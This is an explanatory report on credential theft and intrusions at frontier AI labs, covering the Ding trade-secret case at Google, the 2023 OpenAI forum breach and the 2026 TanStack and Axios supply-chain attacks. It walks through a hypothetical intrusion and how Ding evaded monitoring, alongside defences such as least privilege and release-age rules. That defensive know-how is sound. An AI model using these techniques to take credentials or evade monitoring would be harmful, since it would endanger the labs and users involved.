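# Stolen credentials and undetected intrusions at frontier AI labs, and how the breaches are disclosed

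## What an AI lab has to protect and how stolen credentials open it

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable AI models. Like other software companies, they keep source code and customer data, but they also keep trained models that cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to make and fit on a few disks. Since 2022, intruders have entered the internal systems of several labs and some of their suppliers. In most of the known cases, they used a valid credential that had been leaked, shared too widely or stolen. A credential is anything that proves identity to a computer system, such as a password, token, key or certificate.

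### What a thief would want

An AI lab's most obvious target for theft is its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights, suitable computers and knowledge of the architecture (the layout the numbers fit into) can run the model, and a capable thief might work out the architecture from the weights. The thief avoids the cost of training. RAND (2024), a US research organisation that studied how to protect weights, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and newer models have long since exceeded both figures. RAND put the cost of the computing power needed to run a stolen model at under a cent per thousand words. The copy runs without the lab's restrictions or monitoring. Frontier weights run to terabytes, so copying them takes a while and shows up in network traffic. An egress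 limit, which caps how much data can leave a protected network and how fast, slows the copying further. RAND grades defences of this kind on a five-level scale.

Source code and research notes are far smaller than model weights and can be worth as much. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, close to a threefold gain each year. Stolen weights give a thief one model to use immediately, while a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, if the thief has the computers, data and engineers to build any. A thief without them can still sell the method. Some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to pass on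 in a phone call, which an egress limit would not stop.

Training and evaluation systems are valuable to intruders for their computing power alone. Security Boulevard's *Attackers Used AI to Breach an AWS Environment in 8 Minutes* (2026) describes intruders who used stolen cloud credentials to run AI models at the victim's expense, then started a machine that would have cost $23,600 a month if nobody had caught it. At a lab, these systems also hold unreleased models and their test results, from which a competitor could learn what the lab will release next and an attacker could learn which safeguards fail. An intruder who can change training code could also tamper with the model itself.

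A signing key proves that software or a token is authentic, and whoever steals it can forge what it signs. The key is valuable because other people trust its signatures, so a customer's computer will install a forged update if the signature checks out. Customer data has an established criminal market, which extortion has begun to extend to AI assets. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that Google's analysts have seen several extortion groups steal models, prompts, source code and research. SiliconANGLE describes a case in which extortionists stole a healthcare company's model and drug research, then demanded money for not publishing them, which they could do without running the model.

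### Credentials and how they fail

People log in with a password, and most companies now also require a second proof, such as a code from a phone. A token is a string of characters that a program presents instead of a password. Anyone who holds the token has the access it grants until it expires or someone revokes it. A service-account key similarly lets a program, such as a nightly job that copies test results, log in to its own account. A thief can use a signing key to gain access indirectly, by making new tokens.

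Engineers use the word "secret" for a credential that software stores for its own use. The SE Radio podcast episode *Dwayne McDaniel on the Engineering Challenges of Secrets Management* (2026) defines a secret as anything in plain text that grants access when someone uses it. Plain text is easy to copy, and GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) traced about 28% of leaks to places outside code, such as chat messages and support tickets, where people paste keys that colleagues need in a hurry.

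The most common failure is a credential leaked in public. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding secrets, counted 28.65 million new ones in 2025 in public code on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site. Wiz's *Exposure Report* found working secrets from 65% of the companies on the Forbes list of fifty leading private AI firms. One was a token in a deleted fork (a copy of a code repository), and it gave access to about 1,000 private models.

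If forty people and a dozen programs share one key, the log shows which key was used but not who used it, and revoking the key disrupts everyone's work. When an account has more rights than it needs, a thief who steals it gets more access. Accounts with more rights also sell for more. SpyCloud's *Top Takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* gives prices of about $700 for access to an ordinary account and $1,300 for an administrator's.

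Many credentials keep working for years because their owners never rotate them, which means replacing them with new ones so that the old ones stop working. GitGuardian retested secrets that had worked in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026. *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) reports a scan of ten million websites that found 1,748 working credentials, which had been exposed for 12 months on average. Of these, 181 were for OpenAI's services. About half of the credentials disappeared from the sites within two weeks after the researchers wrote to the owners, so many owners had probably not known about the exposure. Owners can also be hard to reach. Almost half of Wiz's warnings to AI companies never reached them or got no answer.

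Across industry as a whole, though, attackers now enter more often through software flaws than with stolen credentials. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that this is the first time this has happened in the 19 years of Verizon's annual breach study. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which draws on the Google-owned firm's incident investigations, attributes 32% of 2025 intrusions with a known entry point to software flaws and 9% to stolen credentials, down from 16% a year earlier. These figures cover only how intruders first get in, and an intruder who enters through a flaw usually looks for credentials next.

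### An invented intrusion

Suppose an engineer at an AI lab writes a script at home to check whether her training runs have crashed. She pastes in an access token for the lab's code-hosting service and saves the script to her public GitHub repository. The next morning she notices the mistake and deletes the file, but the token remains in the repository's history, and an automated scanner already found it overnight.

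The token gives read access to every repository in the lab, because that was the default when she created it, and it never expires. Overnight, the intruder uses it to copy four hundred repositories from a rented server abroad. A filter that blocks publication of any file containing what looks like a token would have prevented the leak. If the lab had set the code host to accept tokens only from the lab's own network, the leaked token would have been useless to the intruder. The code host's audit log records every copy, along with the token and server used, and shows that she normally touches only three repositories.

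Next the intruder searches the copies for anything that looks like a key. The lab has no log of this, since the search runs on the intruder's own machine. The intruder finds a service-account key for the lab's cloud in a two-year-old deployment script. This is the most plausible step in the story. GitGuardian found internal repositories about six times as likely as public ones to contain secrets, and Mandiant investigated several real intrusions in which attackers took code repositories and searched them for keys. The lab could have avoided storing a key by having its cloud issue credentials on request that expire after an hour, or it could at least have rotated the key. The first trace appears in the cloud provider's log, as a request to identify the key's account, which a deployment script seldom needs to make. Demir and colleagues used the same harmless request to test whether the Amazon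 keys they found were live.

The key belongs to an account that starts test machines. During an outage someone gave the account administrator rights, and nobody took them back, so it can also read the lab's central secrets store. In four minutes the intruder reads all six hundred secrets, including the password to the storage that holds the model weights. Moving from one account or machine to others like this is called lateral movement. Privilege escalation means turning limited access into greater access, and the lab had already done this by giving the account administrator rights. Under least privilege, the rule that each person or program gets only the access its task needs, the account could have read only two secrets. The store's access log has the clearest evidence of the night, because it shows that an account that reads the same two entries every evening has read six hundred. This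 evidence is also the last to appear. By then, revoking the engineer's token no longer helps much, because the intruder holds hundreds of other credentials.

The pace is realistic. In the case Security Boulevard described, the intruders took eight minutes to go from stealing a credential to running their own code in the victim's cloud, including the time they spent finding out which accounts had administrator rights.

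### Why a valid credential is hard to notice

Each of those log entries records a success because the code host checked the token and found it genuine. There was no malicious program for antivirus software to recognise and no series of wrong password guesses. In the cases Mandiant categorises as stolen credentials, the first evidence of malicious activity is typically a successful login.

The remaining evidence is the context of the request: where it came from, at what hour, how much was requested and whether the account has done such a thing before. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the summary that accompanies Mandiant's data, therefore advises companies to look for departures from an established baseline, such as unusual bulk requests. Credentials used by programs need this monitoring most. They rarely have a second factor and often have too many rights, and their misuse may not set off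 the alerts that a suspicious human login would, as Flare's *Attack on Identity* points out.

Rules that flag departures from a baseline can produce thousands of false alerts for every real one, because nearly all credential use is legitimate. If a lab's systems record ten million uses of credentials a day, and a rule wrongly flags one legitimate use in 100,000, it produces 100 false alerts a day, or 36,500 a year. If one real intrusion a year triggers the rule five times, the chance that any given alert is real is about one in 7,300. Tightening the rule so that it flags a tenth as many legitimate uses would cut the false alerts to 3,650 a year, but it may well miss a patient thief who copies twenty repositories instead of four hundred.

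A central service collects logs from the lab's systems, and any activity that matches a detection rule raises an alert with a severity rating. The analyst on duty sorts the alerts, a step known as triage. For each one, the analyst finds out who owns the account and how else it was used that day, perhaps asks the owner, and then either closes the alert as harmless or declares an incident. An intrusion can go undetected if nobody collected the relevant log, if no rule covered it, or if the alert was rated low priority and left for later. Such delays have become more dangerous. Kutscher reports that in 2022 the first intruder typically took more than eight hours to hand access to a second group, which does the serious damage, and that by 2025 the median was 22 seconds.

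Decoy credentials avoid much of the arithmetic because they have no legitimate use, so almost any attempt to use one is an alert worth opening. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes decoy servers holding files of what looked like Amazon cloud credentials. On 29 August 2026 a machine in Tokyo took seventeen sets. Ten seconds later the credentials were used in nineteen requests to the cheapest text model on Amazon's service for running AI models. Amazon refused them all because the decoys carried no permissions. A machine in Brussels did the same on 3 September, again in ten seconds. The thief's software also searched for the files in which popular AI coding tools keep their keys. hrbrmstr could not tell whether the thief meant to resell working keys, use the models for free or find out what else the credentials opened, and one operator may be behind all of this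 activity. Still, rotating leaked keys nightly is far too slow to stop software that tries them within seconds.

Research systems are harder to defend than the services customers use. A chatbot's servers repeat a few tasks using code that colleagues have reviewed, and a customer who sends a question never touches the weights. RAND observed that most uses of a model do not require free access to read its weights, so a lab can put a narrow, copy-resistant interface in front of them. A researcher, however, may need to open the weights, change them, run code written that morning on a thousand processors, and keep a job going for weeks without a credential expiring halfway. Because this work is irregular, detection rules have very little normal activity to compare it against. Knowledge is also spread across laptops, documents and chat channels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that, at the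 higher levels of protection, dividing this knowledge into strict compartments would restrict daily work more than guarding the weights does.

### How long intrusions last

Three intervals describe the course of an intrusion. Time to detection runs from the intruder's first entry until the defender recognizes the intrusion. Time to containment runs from detection until the defender has cut off the intruder's access. Time to disclosure also starts at detection and ends when the company tells someone, so it depends heavily on whom the company tells and on any legal duty to notify. If the imaginary lab's intruder first used the token on 3 March, an analyst understood what had happened on 17 March, and the lab revoked the last stolen credential on 19 March, then detection took 14 days and containment took two. If the lab wrote to customers on 2 April and to the public on 1 May, disclosure took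 16 days for customers and 45 for the public.

The median dwell time, meaning how long an intruder is present before being detected, was 14 days in Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 11 the year before. The 52% of companies that found the intruder themselves took a median of 9 days, while those alerted by an outsider, such as the police, took 25. About 12% of intrusions lasted more than six months, while 41.5% were discovered within a week. For espionage, the likelier motive of a state that wants a lab's weights or research, the median was 122 days. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days, and Kutscher warns that in long intrusions this leaves them unable to see how the intruder got in.

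IBM's annual study of breaches gives much longer times. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* quotes IBM's averages as 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it, 247 in all. Part of the gap arises because IBM reports a mean, which a few multi-year cases can pull far upward, while Mandiant reports a median. The two also draw on different sets of companies. In IBM's data, according to the security company Enzoic, breaches through valid accounts took 243 days from start to containment, slightly less than the average for all breaches. This complicates the common assumption that such breaches take longer than others.

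## Google and OpenAI, 2022 to 2023: two thefts the public learned of late

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, used his own credentials to copy more than a thousand confidential files about the company's AI computers between May 2022 and May 2023. Google discovered most of the copying almost eight months after it ended, and prosecutors made the theft public in March 2024. In early 2023, an outsider broke into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of the company's technology from staff discussions. OpenAI told its staff and board, but not the police or the public. The public learned of the theft from a newspaper in July 2024.

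### What Ding took

Ding joined Google in May 2019 to work on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres, where the company trains models such as Gemini. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sorts the stolen trade secrets into seven categories. These cover Google's own AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU); the machines Google builds around TPUs and around the graphics chips (GPUs) it buys; the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer; and a custom network card that moves data between them. None of the categories contains model weights, so the files gave Ding no model to run, but they described much of the hardware and software for training one.

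The number of files grew as the case went on. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) put it at more than 500, and a year later it was more than 1,000. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives the government's total as 1,255 documents, with an estimated 14,000 pages. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports 14,000 files, but 1,255 documents of about eleven pages each seems more likely. Prosecutors claimed only 105 of the documents as trade secrets.

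The value of those 105 documents was one of the main disputes at the trial. Government experts testified that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a system that took Google more than ten years to build (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*, 2026). Steve Novak, an engineer and defence expert, testified that nobody could replicate Google's technology from them, although some of the information would be valuable to competitors (Miller, *Google supercomputing tech couldn't be copied using stolen docs, US jury hears*, 2026). Both opinions could be right, since such designs save time only for a company that can afford to build the system, and Ding's company was still looking for investors.

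In June 2022, soon after the copying began, the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, offered Ding his first outside job, as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. By the end of May 2023 Ding had also founded his own company, Zhisuan, which proposed to build software for managing AI supercomputers. He didn't tell Google about the job or the company. Prosecutors argued that the uploads were tied to his business, and that he copied more documents when potential investors asked for more technical detail.

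### Why Google's monitoring missed it

Google had several systems that should have made this difficult. One checked and logged certain transfers of data out of the company's network. Another compared where an employee logged in with the door where their badge was last scanned, and alerted the security team if the two conflicted. The company also automatically limited network access for staff travelling to China.

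Ding got past the first of these by moving the contents of documents in a form that no longer carried the marks identifying them as Google's, as a Google security manager explained to the jury, according to the trial summaries in Law360's *USA v. Ding*. The transfers left records, which investigators later found, but nothing in them had prompted anyone to look. The volume was also far too small for an egress limit to catch. Spread evenly over the 346 days of copying, 1,255 documents come to fewer than four a day.

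Ding had legitimate access, but the two sides dispute how many other people had it too. Prosecutors wrote in the indictment that Google restricted the trade secrets to employees who needed them for their jobs. Ding's lawyers answered that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the 105 documents, and that Google's confidentiality labels made little sense. One file marked "Confidential" was an image of a cartoon. If the lawyers' figure is right, Google could have learned little from seeing that Ding had opened one of those documents, because so many people were allowed to. Stricter defences against insiders start by reducing the number of people with access.

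The lawyers raised this because information counts as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to protect it, and they argued that Google had not. The jury disagreed. But measures can be reasonable and still fall well short of stopping an employee who knows how the monitoring works, so the verdict is weak evidence that Google's protection was good.

### What finally raised suspicion

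On 2 December 2023 Ding, who was in China, uploaded more files from Google's network to a second personal account. Google's monitoring detected this upload but had missed the earlier ones, and the indictment does not explain why. Ding told an investigator on 8 December that he wanted the files as evidence of his work and did not intend to leave Google. He signed a statement that he had deleted all the company information he had, but he did not mention the thousand files he had copied earlier.

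Google apparently believed him for three weeks. During that time he downloaded the stolen documents from his cloud account to his own computer. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* dates the download to less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, which means he had already signed the statement. On 14 December he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January.

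Around 29 December Google learned that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing on 24 November. It suspended his network access, locked his laptop remotely and searched his network history, where it found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Investigators also reviewed footage from the entrance to his building, where another employee had scanned Ding's badge on 4, 6 and 8 December, at his request, so that he would seem to be at work in the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) identifies this employee as a former intern of Ding's. It is not clear from the indictment whether the system that compared badges with login locations had raised an alert.

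So the evidence had been in Google's own records for up to 19 months, and a public talk by Ding led the company to it. When an investigator questioned him on 8 December, an alert had already singled him out. Searching one person's older uploads takes far less work than examining everyone's, and a search that day would probably have found the thousand files before Ding downloaded them. The investigator had heard an ordinary explanation, though, and most employees who save work files to a personal account are not spies. Google at least still had the records. A company that deletes its logs after 90 days, as many do, would have found nothing from before October.

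The FBI searched Ding's home and seized his devices on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight. A week later it searched the two cloud accounts and found the files. The public heard about the case on 6 March, when Attorney General Merrick Garland announced the charges at a lawyers' conference in San Francisco (Fortune, 2024).

### The verdict, and what the judge left of it

In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a San Francisco jury took three hours to convict Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category. Economic espionage also requires the thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. The prosecution relied partly on Ding's application to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China reach an international level of computing power.

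On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions and let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The espionage convictions failed because the charged thefts ended in April 2023, while the evidence that Ding wanted to work with state bodies came from that autumn. Prosecutors pointed to his download that December, when those plans did exist, but at a hearing before the ruling the judge doubted that they had ever presented it to the jury as a theft. He later called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

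Ding still faced up to ten years on each theft count, but on 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. He was also fined $2,500 according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026), or $25,000 according to *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026). Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network, which consists of five Chinese entities according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). The government therefore still treats the case as a matter of foreign policy, although it failed to prove that Ding meant to help a foreign state.

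His lawyers maintained throughout that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. If that is true, the FBI's search in January 2024 may have come early enough to prevent the documents from being used or passed on.

### An intruder in OpenAI's staff forum

Far less is public about the OpenAI case, which never reached a court. Nearly all the public information comes from a New York Times report based on two anonymous sources who knew of the incident, which The Star republished as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Early in 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The report does not explain how the intruder got in, so it is unclear whether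 this case also involved a stolen credential.

It is also hard to judge how serious the loss was. The Times described the stolen material as details about the design of OpenAI's technologies, but ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* reports that no training data, algorithms or results are believed to have been exposed. A discussion among researchers can reveal an idea without containing any of those, though it can also include much speculation and complaint.

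In April 2023, OpenAI's executives told employees about the theft at a company-wide meeting and also informed the board. They decided against telling the public because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not consider the theft a threat to national security, since they believed the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. They did not inform the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

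Some employees were not reassured. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who managed technical programmes aimed at preventing serious harm from future AI, wrote to the board that OpenAI was doing too little to keep the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. He objected that a state could have broken into the same systems just as easily. Even if the executives were right about who the intruder was, an intelligence service has more staff and patience than one person working alone, so it could presumably get in too, and it may be harder to notice.

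The intruder failed to reach the better-protected systems, which might have stopped a state too. That is reassuring about the models, but less so about research ideas, since staff discussed the technology in the forum itself.

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024. He said the company accused him of leaking other information, but that its real motive was political. Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company appreciated the concerns he had raised, that they "did not lead to his separation", and that it disagreed with many of the claims he had since made about its work. The Times report does not establish which account of the motive is right.

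The newspaper published its account on 4 July 2024. By then OpenAI had set up a Safety and Security Committee. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, had joined both the committee and the board.

### What outsiders could have done with the news

OpenAI's first reason for silence, that no customer data was taken, justifies not writing to customers, who had lost nothing and had no password to change. Breach laws in most US states similarly tie notice to leaks of personal data, though some newer rules for AI developers go further. But Ding took no customer data from Google either, and few people would conclude that Google should therefore have kept the theft secret.

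A warning might have helped other AI labs, depending on how the intruder got in. If the intruder used a weakness in messaging software that several labs shared, or a trick that would also work on other labs' employees, those labs could have searched their own logs for the same traces. If the intruder guessed a weak password, there was little to pass on. Either way, a private call between security teams would have been enough and would have avoided most of the embarrassment.

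The decision not to call the FBI is the hardest to defend, because the FBI could have done more. OpenAI's second reason depended on having identified the intruder correctly, which the company believed but did not know. Investigators can compare the servers and methods used in one break-in with those from many others, which a single victim cannot do. A private individual can also sell stolen material to a government. Ding's case shows how much timing can matter, as agents reached his home a day before he was due to leave the country. Those agents had a name and an address, whereas an anonymous intruder abroad might never have been caught, but OpenAI still had little to lose by reporting the theft.

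Although the public could not have used the news to protect any system, it would have given people outside OpenAI evidence for judging the company's security at a time when lawmakers were considering rules for AI companies and businesses were deciding whether to trust them with their data. Waiting a few weeks would have been reasonable, because announcing a break-in before closing the way in may attract a second one, but that can hardly explain a silence of more than a year.

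In the executives' favour, the stakes looked lower then. Daniela Amodei, president of the rival lab Anthropic, told the Times in 2024 that society would probably not suffer great harm if its latest technology were stolen. But she was talking about the models of the day, not research ideas.

### The dates

Google took 587 days to discover the main theft, counting from Ding's first known upload rather than from 2019, when his access began. That is nearly five times the 122-day median that Mandiant found for espionage intrusions, though that median is a poor comparison for an employee with valid access. The public learned of the theft 68 days after Google did. For OpenAI, only the delay before the public learned can be estimated, at 14 to 15 months from the staff meeting to the newspaper report.

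| | Google: Ding's copying | OpenAI: staff forum |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 21 May 2022 (first known upload) | Early 2023, exact date not public |
| Detection | Between 2 and 8 December 2023 for the last upload; about 29 December for the main theft | By April 2023, exact date not public |
| Who detected it | Google: its monitoring caught the last upload, and its investigators found the rest after learning of the Beijing talk | Not public |
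| Containment | About 29 December 2023 (network access); 6 January 2024 (FBI seizure of devices) | Not public |
| Disclosure to authorities | FBI involved by 6 January 2024 | None, according to the Times report |
| Disclosure to others | Public: 6 March 2024, by prosecutors | Staff and board: April 2023; public: 4 July 2024, by The New York Times |

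## OpenAI, May 2026: credentials stolen through a malicious software package

On 11 May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of TanStack, a popular family of free components for building websites, which infected two OpenAI employees' machines with malware. The malware stole credentials from code repositories that also held the certificates OpenAI uses to prove that an app is its own. OpenAI told the public two days later, far sooner than after the 2023 break-in to its staff forum, though this time it also needed users to act. A similar attack had reached the company six weeks earlier, and OpenAI was still rolling out the protections it chose in response.

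### How installing a package can cost a company its credentials

Programmers build on packages, pieces of code that other people publish in a public registry. For JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, the registry is npm. Most packages rely on other packages, so one install command can fetch hundreds, often the newest compatible version of each. A package can also include a script that runs during installation, before anyone has looked at the code. Companies' build servers, which assemble and test software, run install commands all day with nobody watching.

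A supply-chain attack reaches a target through software or services it gets from others. According to TanStack's own account, which traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces, the attacker proposed a change to the project's public code. TanStack's build system automatically ran the proposed code, which left malicious files in storage that the release system also used. Almost eight hours later, when a maintainer approved two unrelated changes, the release system ran the malicious files. They took a short-lived publishing token from the system's memory and used it to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC. npm accepted the packages because the token was genuine.

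The malware searched each machine that installed an infected package for cloud credentials, GitHub and npm tokens, and the keys that developers use to log in to other computers. If the victim maintained packages, the malware published infected versions of those too. NewMaxx (2026), in *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)*, counted at least 169 infected packages by the next day, including some from the French AI lab Mistral. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* attributes the attack to a group known as TeamPCP. According to Security Boulevard (2026), the group also compromised LiteLLM, a tool for connecting programs to AI models.

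Nobody could have reacted fast enough to protect every machine. The software company Grafana Labs, another victim, found that its build servers had run the malicious code by 19:21. A scanner from the security company Socket flagged every malicious version within six minutes of publication, according to Appwrite, and an outside researcher posted a full analysis at about 19:50. TanStack had no alerts of its own. It could not delete most of the files because npm does not let maintainers remove a package that others depend on, and npm's staff took them down only later that evening, according to Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack*. TanStack's engineers thought they had been lucky that the malware broke their tests, which drew attention to it. A more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

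### What the malware took from OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware gained access to "a limited subset" of the internal code repositories that the two employees could reach. OpenAI confirmed that the malware had copied "limited credential material" from those repositories, but no other information or code. The company found no evidence that anyone had misused the credentials, reached customer data or production systems, or altered its software.

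Those repositories also contained signing certificates for OpenAI's apps. A signing certificate ties a signing key to a company's name. OpenAI did not say whether the thief had copied the certificates, but it wrote that its signing keys for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android "were impacted" and that it was replacing the certificates as a precaution.

Two employees' everyday access should not have extended to the signing keys for four platforms. A company can keep such a key in a dedicated device that signs software on request and never releases the key. Malware on a laptop might still request a signature, but the device would log the request and the malware could not copy the key.

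### The response, and how early "no misuse" was

OpenAI isolated the affected machines and accounts, then revoked the employees' login sessions, since a stolen session can let a thief use an account without the password. Next it rotated every credential in the affected repositories. It also temporarily restricted the workflows that deploy new code, which made it harder for anyone with a credential that still worked to change a product. An outside forensics firm joined the investigation, and OpenAI began replacing its certificates. Isolating the machines first was sensible because, as NewMaxx warned, this malware could wipe a machine when someone revoked the token it had stolen.

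Rotating credentials helps only if none are missed. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) describes how the company rotated its credentials after the attack but missed one. On 14 May an intruder used that credential to start copying all of the company's repositories. Grafana Labs received a ransom demand the next day and refused to pay.

The delay was much longer at CrowdSec, a French security company. The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026) reports that an attacker copied 170 private GitHub repositories on 22 May, using a token from the account of an employee who had just left. CrowdSec learned of the theft only when the code appeared on a forum on 16 September.

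Both thefts took place after 13 May, when OpenAI announced that it had found no misuse. By then OpenAI had at most two days of activity to examine. The finding is fairly reassuring about the credentials OpenAI had already rotated, since they no longer worked, but less so about the macOS certificate, which stayed valid for another month.

### Why the old macOS certificate stayed valid until June

macOS makes two checks on a newly downloaded app. It looks for a valid certificate, and it looks for notarization, a record that Apple has scanned the app for malware. OpenAI arranged for Apple to stop notarizing anything new under the old certificate. A forged app would then have a genuine OpenAI signature but no notarization, and macOS would block it unless the user overrode the warning. Revoking the certificate would close that gap, but it would also block new downloads and first launches of OpenAI's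 real apps in their older versions. OpenAI therefore planned the revocation for 12 June, 30 days after the announcement, and promised to bring it forward if it saw any misuse. A later analysis gives the deadline as 26 June, so OpenAI may have extended it.

The company had already revoked an earlier certificate on 8 May, after four weeks' notice and messages inside the apps, but many users had still not updated. According to heise's *Alleged malware*, macOS warned them that ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex or the browser Atlas contained malware, and moved the app to the trash. AppleInsider quotes a user asking on 11 May, the day of the TanStack attack, whether Atlas really was malware. Immediate revocation this time would have brought the same warning to everyone with an older version, including people who had reinstalled their apps that week.

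Some of those people would have searched the web for a new copy, which is also risky. *Fake Codex Download Uses Google Sites to Deliver macOS Malware* (Mascellino, 2026) describes fake Codex pages that reached Mac users through sponsored search results. The pages used ClickFix, a trick that persuades people to run a harmful command themselves and doesn't require a stolen certificate.

During the month's delay, an attacker could have sent a forged app to a few chosen people, with instructions for overriding the warning. OpenAI reviewed the record of notarizations and found nothing unexpected, but that record would not include a forgery that nobody submitted to Apple. The delay still looks like the better choice for most Mac users, because their computers would block a forged app by default, while acting sooner was certain to cause disruption. A company that expected to be a target could update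 its machines the same day.

This reasoning does not apply to Windows, because notarization is Apple's check. OpenAI told Windows users they did not need to take any action. It re-signed the Windows apps with a new certificate but gave no date for revoking the old one, and it did not describe any similar way of blocking forged apps.

### The Axios incident and the unfinished rollout

The certificate that OpenAI revoked on 8 May had been at risk since 31 March, when hackers took over a developer's account and published two infected versions of Axios, a package that programs use to send requests over the web. *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026), from the unrelated news site Axios, reports that Google linked the campaign to a North Korean group, so this was a different attacker from TeamPCP.

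OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains that an automated job for signing Mac apps, which had access to the signing certificate, had downloaded and run one of the infected versions. OpenAI concluded from the order and timing of the job's steps that the malware had probably not copied the certificate, but replaced the certificate anyway. The company blamed a misconfiguration in which the job followed a movable version label instead of naming one exact version, and had no minimum release age, a required wait before installing new releases.

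Afterwards OpenAI began to phase in that rule more widely, along with software that checks where new packages come from and better protection for credentials in its build systems. The two employees' machines had not received the new configuration by 11 May, and OpenAI acknowledged that the configuration would have prevented the download. The version numbers in OpenAI's two notices show that the macOS certificate at risk in May was the replacement it had issued in April.

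Phasing in the new rule is defensible, since applying it to every developer's machine at once can disrupt a lot of people's work. But machines that could reach the new signing certificate should have been among the first to get the rule, because OpenAI had nearly lost the old certificate in the Axios attack, and 41 days had passed since then.

### How a minimum release age works

Suppose npm withdraws a malicious package h hours after its release, and a company's machines install only packages that are at least d hours old. If d is less than h, the machines can install the malicious package for h − d hours, from the time it is d hours old until npm withdraws it. If d is greater than h, npm withdraws the package before the machines can install it.

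The infected Axios packages were live for three hours, according to CPO Magazine, so h was 3. A one-hour wait would have left two hours of exposure, and a one-day wait none. For TanStack, h is less certain, but npm removed the files the same evening, so a one-day wait would have been enough there too. Malware that takes three days to find is a harder case:

| Wait before installing (d) | Exposure if h = 3 | Exposure if h = 72 | Extra delay for a security fix |
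|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 hours | 72 hours | None |
| 24 hours | None | 48 hours | 24 hours |
| 168 hours (one week) | None | None | 168 hours |

The last column shows the rule's drawback, which is that it also delays security fixes, since they arrive as new releases. The delay matters because a published fix can show attackers where the flaw is. A company can waive the wait for urgent fixes, provided that someone checks each one, since an attacker can label malware an urgent fix. The rule would also have delayed TanStack's clean replacement releases, but waiting machines could have stayed on the last good version, which for most of the packages dated from 15 March, according to OSV's *Malware in @tanstack* (2026).

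Bad releases can still be discovered if every company waits, because Socket's scanner examines packages as they appear, whether or not anyone has installed them. The rule works less well against malware that scanners miss, which could stay undetected for longer than any company would be willing to wait.

### What OpenAI told the public on 13 May

The notice served ordinary users well. In it, OpenAI listed the Mac apps to update and the deadline, confirmed that passwords and customers' access keys were safe, and warned against installers from ads, emails and other websites. The company also volunteered that the two machines had lacked a protection that would have stopped the attack.

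OpenAI did not say when the infection happened, when it was discovered or when the thief lost access, only that it had acted "immediately". It also did not say how many repositories were involved, what kinds of credentials were taken or whether it had informed the authorities. It did not immediately answer a request from Reuters for more details, according to NTD's *OpenAI Says No User Data Breached After Security Issue With Open-Source Library*. OpenAI may not have known some of this after two days. Grafana Labs took six weeks to publish its review, which gives the times of the main events to the minute, including those that resulted from its own mistake.

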